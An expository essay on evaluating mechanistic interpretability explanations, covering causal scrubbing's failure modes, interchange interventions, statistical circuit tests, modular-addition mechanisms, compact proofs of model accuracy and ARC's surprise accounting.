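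Suppose the original input is HARD and its correct answer is 1. If the replacement is also HARD, the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. If the replacement is EASY, the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10, so the average is 5 points. An EASY original averages only 0.25, because half of its guesses become "I don't know". The scrubbed model therefore averages (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's average.

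If we shuffle the model's outputs instead, EASY inputs average 0.25 and HARD inputs average −2.5, which gives a baseline of −1.125. The formula for the fraction of loss recovered also works with points:

(2.625 + 1.125) / (0.25 + 1.125) = 273%.

A score of 273% would make most researchers suspicious, but a change in the points awarded can hide the error. If a right answer in HARD mode earned 0.5 points instead of 10, the scrubbed model would average 0.25 in both modes, and the same false hypothesis would score exactly 100%.

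A simple check is to compare the interpretation's outputs with the model's before any swaps. The two disagree on every HARD input. The researcher can also require replacements to have the same mode as the original. The model then always says "I don't know" in HARD mode, and its average returns to 0.25 under the original rules. The large drop shows that the score came from swaps between modes.

### Errors that cancel

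Swaps can also make a model better on some inputs and worse on others while its average performance stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructed two examples.

In one example, the input is two random bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. The swaps keep the second bit and draw the first at random, so the model is still wrong half the time. The post counts this as 100% of the model's performance recovered, but shuffling the labels also gives an error of 0.5, so the fraction recovered is 0/0.

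The other example avoids this problem. The model adds three digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the final number doesn't matter. The swaps produce four equally common cases:

| Final number | Replacement | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels raises it to 6, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, but the shuffled baseline would be about 55.5, so the score would still be 96%.

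Errors can cancel like this only if the model makes mistakes. If its loss is zero on every input, no swap can lower it, so an average that stays at zero means no input got worse. The post therefore urges caution with models that generalise poorly. It also recommends looking at individual inputs. In the second example, the error rises or falls by 2 on half of them.

### Checking individual inputs

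A commenter on the post suggested averaging the size of the change in loss on each input, so that improvements can't offset damage. Another preferred to compare the two models' outputs directly. Besides the usual objection about noise, one of the method's developers pointed out that comparing outputs would penalise an explanation for omitting a heuristic that sometimes fires without changing average performance.

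The critic replied that such a heuristic could be crucial on new data, and that a leftover memorised circuit could be harmless on one dataset but ruin performance on another. The developer had said they wanted to explain good performance in order to predict whether it would carry over to new data. For that purpose, I think the critic is right about heuristics.

Testing individual inputs also exposed failures in published circuits. For each of three circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and resampled everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is zero when the two match and grows when the circuit gives a low probability to tokens that the model gives a high one.

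| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 (using natural logarithms) would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of only 0.6%. So the IOI circuit's output is far from the model's even on average. The test was harsher than the usual one with matched prompts, since the replacements could differ in place and object as well as in names.

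The worst cases suggest what the circuits are missing. For IOI, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain that word.

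The Greater-Than failures were milder. In the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's. These prompts had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, while the replacement had an early year, which allows nearly any answer.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples such a test needs. To have 95% confidence in an upper bound on the 99th percentile, a researcher can draw 1,049 independent pairs and use the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile. This says nothing about the very worst input, which may be far worse and too rare to turn up.

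### Changing the claimed feature

Causal scrubbing keeps each claimed feature the same and changes everything else. A researcher can also change the feature itself and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

The general method is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces one part's activation with the one it has on a source input, then makes the matching replacement in the interpretation graph. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network and the interpretation give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* points out that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it.

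The paper's example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that one part of the network computes whether the first pair matches and another part does the same for the second.

- The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
- The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, in which the second pair matches.
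- If the part that checks the second pair gets its activation from the source, the interpretation has two matching pairs and predicts "true".

The paper's network has weights set by hand to follow this algorithm, and it passes every such test. The 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each part, and replacing both parts from two different sources gives another 531,441.

This method rejects both false hypotheses whose errors cancel. If the model in the two-bit example returned the second bit, changing that bit would change the output. Changing it never does, and the accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. In the example with the sum, the interpretation leaves out both the final number and the extra 2, so its output never equals the model's and the accuracy is 0%.

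The answer-flipping test in *Circuit Condensation* was of this kind, but even high accuracy would not rule out missing parts. In the example with main, helper and opposing heads, giving the main heads their activations from another sentence makes the model answer with that sentence's name, as the incomplete hypothesis predicts.

### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed behaviour most. If the hypothesis already includes everything that matters, no addition should make much difference. Restoring the opposing heads, making the pieces of noise share an input and matching the game modes are all such additions.

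A join combines the original hypothesis with the adversary's by permitting only the swaps that both permit. Shlegeris suggested in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that this amounts to choosing, among the experiments a hypothesis allows, the one that makes the hypothesis look worst. Ordinary causal scrubbing chooses the most random one.

A join exposes the false hypothesis about two bits only if the adversary adds the right claim. Adding "the first bit matters too" leaves the error at 0.5, but adding "the first bit matters when the second is 0" lowers it to 0.25, because the model is always right on those inputs and the swaps no longer affect them.

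In the sum example, no join changes the average error. Whatever detail the adversary adds, the replacement numbers are still +1 and −1 equally often, so errors of 0 and 4 remain equally common. A commenter proposed a stronger test that does work, using the single worst swap the hypothesis permits. If the replacement is always +1, the average error rises from 2 to 3.

A worst-case result gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, since one rare failure can dominate it, but it is more useful when a rare failure would be serious. The proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* are an extreme version of the worst-case approach.

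Adversarial checking is also hard to automate. If an adversary adds every possible detail to the claim, no swaps are left and the score returns to 100%. The useful additions include only some of the details, and there may be a huge number of combinations to search.

**Incompatible rewrites are an unsolved problem.** Suppose a hypothesis describes a sum as (w + x) + (y + z), but the adversary's objection requires writing it as (w + y) + (x + z). The totals are equal, but neither graph has nodes for the other's intermediate sums. The developers had no general way to join two such hypotheses, and ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it. Forbidding rewrites would rule out many useful hypotheses, including those that split a component into a prediction and a remainder.

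### Which check finds which error

For the examples above, the results are:

| Error | Comparing individual inputs | Interchange interventions | Joining with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted helper and opposing heads | no | no | yes |
| Noise in separate pieces | no | no | yes |
| Leaked answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Cancelling errors, two bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Cancelling errors, sum plus 2 | yes | yes | no |

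In a real network, helper and opposing heads are unlikely to cancel exactly on every input, so comparing individual inputs would often find them too. A researcher with time for only two checks should probably compare individual inputs and then restore omitted parts one at a time, since together these cover every row of the table.

### Claims on which the methods disagree

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can also give different verdicts on the same hypothesis, and neither is always stricter.

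Suppose every node of an interpretation stores the full input, and the last node computes the answer. This interpretation permits no swaps, so it scores 100% under causal scrubbing. Interchange interventions can reject it. When one part of the network gets its activation from a source input, the interpretation predicts the answer for that input, but the network's other parts still carry information about the base input, so its output may differ.

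A false interpretation can get a perfect score by describing identical parts of a network as different checks. Suppose a network has five parts that each test whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs their majority vote. A false interpretation is that two parts test whether the number is at least 5, two test whether it is at most 10, and one tests both, with "true" requiring at least four positive results. Early versions of interchange interventions replaced one part at a time. Replacing one part never changes the network's output, because the other four outvote it. The false interpretation also predicts no change, so its accuracy is 100%.

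Causal scrubbing replaces all five at once. When the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally likely, the original network outputs "true" a third of the time. After scrubbing, it does so only 11/48 of the time (23%), because the replacements for 7 often come from 1 or 18. Later versions of interchange interventions can also replace several parts together and reject the hypothesis.

**Invented mechanisms.** An interpretation might include a calculation that the network never performs and that doesn't affect the final output. Such an interpretation can still pass causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy, because they compare only final outputs. It fails full causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate values to match.

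A hypothesis might mention only one copy of a feature that the network computes twice and averages. Scrambling the other copy usually harms the output, so causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis. Another method, locally consistent abstraction, often accepts it, because the method checks each step separately and the step in the hypothesis is correct.

Checking each step separately also stops small errors from building up. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the interpretation does the same calculation slightly less precisely. Every step is nearly right, but after enough steps the final positions are completely different. Causal scrubbing would give this interpretation a very poor score, though most people would call it a good explanation.

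### Statistical tests of circuits

All of these checks need some standard for how large a difference should count. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* supplies one for circuits, using three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The test tolerates any share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** if the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
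- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than an unnecessary one would. To estimate the effect of unnecessary connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove one of the new connections each time.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from code and four that people had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
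|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can also pass the equivalence test if its errors cancel, for example if it does much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that there was no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with few inputs. The paper did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

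The failures do not mean the circuits are arbitrary. The paper compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did so against random circuits containing 30%.

The effect of removing a circuit was harder to interpret. For all four tasks, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But for IOI and Greater-Than, it also did more damage than replacing everything in the model with activations from a matched prompt. This did not happen with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

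The Greater-Than circuit failed all three strict tests, yet it was the most reliable of the three circuits that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined. Its size may be part of the reason, since about half of its connections can be removed without worsening its match with the model. It can therefore reproduce the model fairly well and still be a poor account of which connections the model needs.

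## How a claim passes while the regularity stays unexplained

A true claim can pass causal scrubbing with a perfect score and still explain almost nothing.

### Two more claims about the three-bit model

The three-bit model from earlier answers 1 if its first two input bits differ and 0 otherwise, and it is always right. One true claim about it is that the whole input matters. Under this claim, two inputs are interchangeable only if they are identical, so causal scrubbing replaces every input with itself. Accuracy stays at 100% because nothing has changed. The same claim would get a perfect score on any network, including one with random weights.

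Another true claim is that the output node carries whether bits one and two differ. This one lets the replacement differ from the reference input. If the reference input is 101, the replacement can be 010, 011, 100 or 101, so all three bits can change. Accuracy is again 100%. The false claim that only bit one matters also permits four replacements for each input but scored 50%, so the perfect score looks impressive.

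The passed test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the claimed feature is also the correct answer. Every replacement has the same label as the reference input, so for each label the scrubbed model gives the same mix of answers as before, and its average accuracy can't change, however the network works. For example, suppose the task is to compute whether two bits differ, and a network answers 1 if either bit is 1. It is wrong only when both bits are 1, so its accuracy is 75%. The claim that it computes whether the bits differ is false, but the swaps leave its accuracy at 75%. In general, testing the claim that a network's output carries the correct answer recovers all of the model's performance whenever the loss depends only on the output and the label. The claim is true of the three-bit model, but the model's accuracy before any swaps already showed that.

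Nor does the claim explain how the network works out whether the bits differ. There are several ways to do it. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and with it we can build two different networks from the bits b1 and b2:

- Network P outputs ReLU(b1 − b2) + ReLU(b2 − b1).
- Network Q outputs (b1 + b2) − 2 × ReLU(b1 + b2 − 1).

P and Q are both right for every pair of bits, and the claim scores 100% on both. But if a faulty sensor sends 0.5 in place of each bit, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1.

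### Keeping a correlation by sampling two values together

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example, credited to Thomas Read, of an unexplained regularity between two layers. The first layer passes on its input x and one extra bit, h(x), where h is a pseudorandom function. This is a fixed rule that gives 1 on half of all inputs, but its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The second layer recomputes h(x) from x and outputs 1 if the result matches the extra bit. The two always match, so the network always outputs 1.

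The example is an objection to methods that estimate a network's average output by modelling one layer at a time. If h is too complicated for the model of the first layer, the extra bit looks like a coin toss independent of x. The second layer's calculation of h(x) then looks like another independent toss. Two such tosses agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 1. The group hopes to fix this by noticing that both layers compute h and modelling h(x) as a single toss.

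Resampling allows a cheaper fix. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 inputs and h is 1 on exactly 500 of them. A researcher could make any of these claims about where the second layer's x and extra bit may come from:

| Claim | Permitted pairs of inputs | How often the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two inputs | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| The same input for both | 1,000 | 100% |
| Any two inputs on which h has the same value | 500,000 | 100% |

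The claim "sample them together" is true and gets a perfect score, but it leaves out h. The researcher observed that x and the bit are related and made the test preserve that relationship. Redwood Research's rule for sharing random inputs preserves it by default.

The claim about h gets the same score but permits 500 times as many pairs. Testing it also requires the researcher to know h, since the procedure uses h's values to choose the replacements. But the claim doesn't specify how either layer computes h.

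The missing explanation matters if the second layer computes a different function, g, which equals h on the 1,000 inputs in the dataset and is unrelated to it everywhere else. All three scores stay the same, but on new inputs the network outputs 1 only half the time. Someone who had worked out from the weights what each layer computes would have seen the difference before running any new inputs.

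### A correlated feature under the wrong name

Suppose a model has to choose between "the" and "le" as the next word, and one of its nodes encodes the language of the text. In the dataset, every French text is about France and every English text is about somewhere else. A researcher claims that the node encodes whether the text is about France.

This claim sorts the texts into the same two groups as the correct one, so it permits the same swaps and scores 100%. The researcher has identified which texts are interchangeable but is wrong about why. An English guide to Paris would show the mistake, but the dataset doesn't contain one.

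Redwood Research warns that if two features are highly, even if not perfectly, correlated, causal scrubbing will not reject a hypothesis that mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other. It calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct, and thinks how serious the problem is depends on how reliable the explanation needs to be.

Suppose half the texts are about France, and 2% of the texts on each subject are in the unexpected language. Two random texts on the same subject are then in the same language with probability 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%. If the model is right when the node has the correct language and wrong otherwise, its accuracy falls from 100% to 96%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the wrong name scores 92%, and it still scores 64% if 10% of the texts are exceptions.

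A researcher who suspects that language is the real explanation can test this by collecting equal numbers of all four combinations of language and subject. The score for the claim about France then falls to 0%, while the score for the claim about language stays at 100%. But a score of 92% gives researchers little reason to suspect language in the first place.

### Interference written off as noise

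If both weights in the previous section's one-neuron model are 1, its output is off by the interference term 2x₁x₂. The hypothesis that this term is noise scores 100%.

For a neuron that represents several features at once, "Causal Scrubbing" recommends rewriting the output as one term for each feature plus an error term, and leaving the error unexplained. That seems reasonable when the network performs well despite the interference, but it doesn't explain when the errors occur.

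Networks tend to share a neuron between features that are rarely present. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, and each is 0 in 90% of cases and about +3.2 or −3.2 (the square root of 10) in the rest. Both are nonzero in only 1% of cases. The error is +20 or −20 in those cases and 0 in all others. The average squared error is 0.01 × 400, or 4, and a researcher who has treated the error as noise knows only this average.

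Now suppose the two features are always nonzero in the same cases, still 10% of the time, with independent signs. Each feature's own distribution is unchanged, but the average squared error rises to 40. The formula 2x₁x₂ predicts this rise, but the average of 4 doesn't.

The network also uses the structure in some errors. Suppose a second neuron subtracts x1x2, which halves the interference and leaves an average squared error of 1. If the researcher treats both terms as noise and draws them from different inputs, the correction no longer matches the interference, and the average rises to 4 + 1 = 5. The increase shows that the hypothesis missed something. If the terms share a random input, the correction still works, the average stays at 1, and the researcher misses the second neuron's role. As with x and h(x), sampling the terms together preserves a regularity that the hypothesis doesn't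 explain.

### Modular addition: the role came before the mechanism

Something similar happened with one of the most studied small networks, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 59, then 40 and 30 give 11. A network can do this by placing the numbers around a circle, like the marks on a clock face, and adding their angles.

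*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. In its account, the MLP receives the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b, and its neurons produce the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The paper confirmed this by keeping only the part of each neuron's activation that depends on that sine and cosine, which reduced the loss by 77%. It also found ten directions in the MLP's activations that seemed to carry the answer. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

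These interventions differ from permitted swaps, but they also leave open how a row of ReLUs, which can only set negative numbers to zero, turns two angles into their sum. They show what the layer produces and that the network depends on it.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that some networks use a variant they called the "pizza" algorithm. To check what the MLP does in these networks, they ran every possible input through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, consider such a list equivalent to no understanding of how the layer works, because the description is as large as the behaviour it describes. They studied "pizza" networks that add modulo 59, which work in four steps:

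1. The network places a and b on a circle, at the angles ka and kb. It does this for a few values of k, the frequency, which sets the spacing of the numbers.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction k(a + b)/2 or in exactly the opposite direction.
3. The MLP doubles this angle, which gives k(a + b). Doubling also removes the ambiguity about direction, because twice half a turn is a full turn.
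4. The network scores each possible answer c by how close the angle kc is to k(a + b).

The third step was the black box. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency. Within a group that shares a frequency, each neuron has its own angle φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side. If we write u for k(a + b)/2 and v for kc, the neuron adds a multiple of ReLU(cos(u + φ)) × cos(v + 2φ) to the score of answer c. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral over all angles from −π to π:

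∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) cos(v + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2u − v).

The right-hand side is largest when v equals 2u, which happens when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer does numerical integration.

When Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the error without running the inputs, and got bounds of 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. The gap between 70% and 5% measures what they still don't understand, mainly how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

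Examining the layer's internals also revealed an effect that the description of its role had missed. The networks' scores hardly weaken when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, although the "pizza" algorithm should produce only a weak signal there because the midpoint of a and b is close to the centre. A formula that includes the weakening explains 86% of the variation in the scores, and one without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the lack of weakening to a smaller component in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which supports the right answer in just those cases.

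The explanation fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. Among those 100, all the integration errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ablations validated the original explanation of how a network performs modular addition, but that later studies found qualitatively different mechanisms when they changed the training settings. An ablation result from one network is therefore limited evidence about another, even if both perform the task equally well.

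*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks made only of ReLU MLPs, in which a and b can enter a neuron at different angles. The neuron's output angle is the sum of the two. This agrees with the "pizza" networks, where a and b enter at the same angle and the output angle is twice that.

The paper also examined networks that had failed to learn the task because many of their training labels were wrong. Some of these networks were right only 0.40% of the time. When the researchers read the angles off the weights and built idealised networks from them, accuracy rose to 95.8%. A test that measures how much performance remains after a swap could not have found this algorithm, because the original networks had almost no accuracy before the swap.

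### The defence of shallow claims

A defender of causal scrubbing can accept all these examples and reply that the method works as intended. Chan and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. They wanted to check whether an interpretation is faithful, and did not intend the test to guarantee that it is mechanistic. By that standard, a vague but true claim should pass.

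Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. Causal scrubbing falls between the two. It swaps activations inside the network, so a wrong account of what passes between nodes will usually lower the score, but the test accepts any calculation inside a node that gives the right results.

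Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants rough control over a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. It would therefore be odd to build a single level of precision into the test.

Noise may also have no better explanation. In the one-neuron model without the correction, the network performs well despite the interference and makes no use of it, so a longer account of the errors wouldn't help explain its performance. Researchers disagree about how far to go in accepting such brute facts, but a rule that allowed none would make most real networks impossible to explain.

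The method's main strength is that a researcher can make a vague claim more specific and test it again. Redwood Research proposes starting with broad claims and adding detail while watching the score. A hypothesis with a single node for "sorts the list" fits every sorting algorithm. If the researcher breaks that node into the steps of one algorithm and the network uses another, the test can reject the new hypothesis.

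Networks P and Q each combine two intermediate values. In P they are ReLU(b1 − b2) and ReLU(b2 − b1), and in Q they are b1 + b2 and ReLU(b1 + b2 − 1). A more specific claim, that one value carries whether the bits are exactly 10 and the other carries whether they are exactly 01, distinguishes the two networks, which the vague claim could not do. The specific claim scores 100% on P. On Q, the swaps mix up cases that must stay separate, and the output is correct only 5 times in 12, or 42%.

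### When the defence holds

The defence works when the researcher will use the claim on the kinds of input it was tested on and needs no more detail than it provides. For example, someone who wants to monitor whether two bits differ can read the output node of either P or Q. Removing the ten directions is likewise enough to disable modular addition in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, and a researcher can do this without knowing anything about integrals.

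A claim that passes can still fail when the inputs change, because the unexplained part may determine what happens next. Causal scrubbing only shows that the inputs in the dataset are interchangeable in the claimed ways. If several mechanisms fit the claim, it is only as reassuring as the worst of them. The Alignment Research Center raises the same concern about estimates of how often an AI system will behave catastrophically, since a good estimate for one set of inputs may be uninformative about the inputs the system receives in practice. Its extreme case is a system that behaves catastrophically only on one particular input that the testers don't know about. A claim can be true of every input they try without limiting what the system does on that one.

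The defence is also weaker when the goal is to detect unusual behaviour or rule out failure. Yip and colleagues argue that if an MLP is unexplained, a large part of the network can vary without contradicting the explanation, which makes it harder to recognise an anomaly or give a strong guarantee.

A claim may also go unrefined because a researcher has to think of a more specific one before testing it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* appeared in January 2023, and the account in terms of integrals followed nearly two years later, in December 2024, even though it concerned a single layer in a toy network that many people were studying. More specific claims also usually score lower, so a researcher who stops early has a better score to report. Adding the claim about depth, for example, lowered the bracket checker's score from 88% to 72%. The developers acknowledged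 that they didn't know how to reward specific explanations, though they considered penalizing vague ones.

### Questions that expose a shallow claim

Once a claim has scored well, a researcher can look for what it leaves out by asking:

- How many of the swaps replaced an input with a different one? For "the whole input matters", none did.
- Would a worse network get the same score? If the claimed feature is the correct answer, it probably would.
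- Could a programmer write a working substitute for each node from the explanation alone? The integral gives the programmer a formula, whereas "x and the bit go together" gives nothing to run.
- Is it possible to build two networks that both fit the explanation but disagree on some new input? If so, which of them is the real one?
- What other features would sort the dataset into the same groups, and what inputs would separate them?
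- If two values have to come from the same input, what makes them agree?
- On which inputs is the remainder large? An error of 20 that appears only when two features occur together has a cause that somebody can look for.

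## Predicting behaviour from the weights instead of sampling it

Under a stricter standard, a researcher would work out a network's average behaviour from its weights, and only then compare the answer with what the network does. Causal scrubbing doesn't require this, because its score is an average over runs of the model. Yip and colleagues came closer by calculating error bounds for one layer of a modular addition network without running inputs through it. Other researchers have tried to do the same for whole networks, with proofs or with estimates that are less certain but usually more accurate.

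### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence would make the proof at least 64 times longer. To shorten it, the researchers needed to know how the model works. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

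One shorter proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the proof checks simpler sequences that contain the largest number (50), the final number (30) and only one of the others. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The proof assumes the least favourable order for the numbers, so it doesn't have to check every order. Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time.

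| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Free parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Two at a time, without separating out averages | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Checking every sequence assumes no structure and leaves about a billion numbers to measure. The proof with at most three different numbers leaves about 16,000 and needs four million times fewer operations, but the bound it proves is lower by less than five percentage points.

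Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation". The proof has to assume that an unexplained part of the network takes the most damaging value, because the explanation doesn't rule it out, whereas resampling would use that part's value on another input.

Separating out averages doubles the bound in the table, which shows how much a little structure helps. For example, suppose we need the minimum of −y + (y + z), where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The y's cancel, leaving z, so the minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately uses y = 10 in the first and y = 0 in the second, which gives −10. For a given y, the second term has an average of y + 0.5. If we move that average into the first term, the first term is always 0.5 and the rest of the second is at least −0.5, so the bound is 0, the exact minimum.

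### Why the bounds get weak

A trick like this works only if somebody knows which quantities cancel. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 usually add up to between about −10 and 10, but unless we can rule out that they all have the same sign, a proof must allow for a total error of 100.

In the largest-of-four models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is almost entirely a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so approximating the product by it alone leaves only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately, which takes less computation. When they allowed for the worst way the separate errors could combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

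A weak bound may therefore mean that the researcher misunderstood the network, or that the network's errors cancel for no reason that anyone could state briefly. There is some evidence that understanding matters. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models in which the main attention pattern was more dominant, which the explanation fitted better. Gross and colleagues still suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

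### Rival explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help compare explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of small network but described different algorithms. The networks combine elements of a mathematical group. For example, given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, the network has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

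Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrix that represents a reordering only exchanges these vectors with one another. They use this to derive a formula for the score the network gives a candidate answer z when the inputs are x and y. The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes x. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves the five objects where they were. They prove that, for certain versions of the formula, the correct answer gets the highest score.

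To test the explanation, the researchers wrote a program that takes the weights and a formal version of the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, although it can then be weak.

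For the 120 reorderings, the program ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. With only the earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues could not get a nontrivial guarantee. This failure reveals a gap in those explanations without depending on a choice of ablation or baseline, but it doesn't refute them, because someone might still find a better way to turn them into proofs.

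The saving is only threefold, and the task is tiny. For a large language model, nobody could check every input, and accumulating errors would be a far worse problem.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their work, has adopted this approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that guarantees for large networks are unworkable because a proof must account for every possible interaction between the parts, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and it is notoriously hard to prove that something has no pattern.

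A heuristic explanation does not need such a proof. Like the argument about twin primes, it assumes no pattern by default, so it treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. Interpretability researchers often reason this way already. When they find that a neuron for curves in an early layer excites a neuron for curves in a later one, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect. That assumption can be wrong, as the negative heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit show.

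ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-four model. It roughly follows the proof that checks at most three different numbers, but it estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its accuracy estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds.

### Surprise accounting

An explanation that may be revised at any time could fit every result by adding exceptions. ARC's safeguard is surprise accounting, which charges for the explanation as well as for what it fails to predict:

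total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so guessing a fair coin toss correctly has a surprise of one bit.

ARC works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

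| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are also related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates in the two halves are also related | 23 | 0 | 23 |

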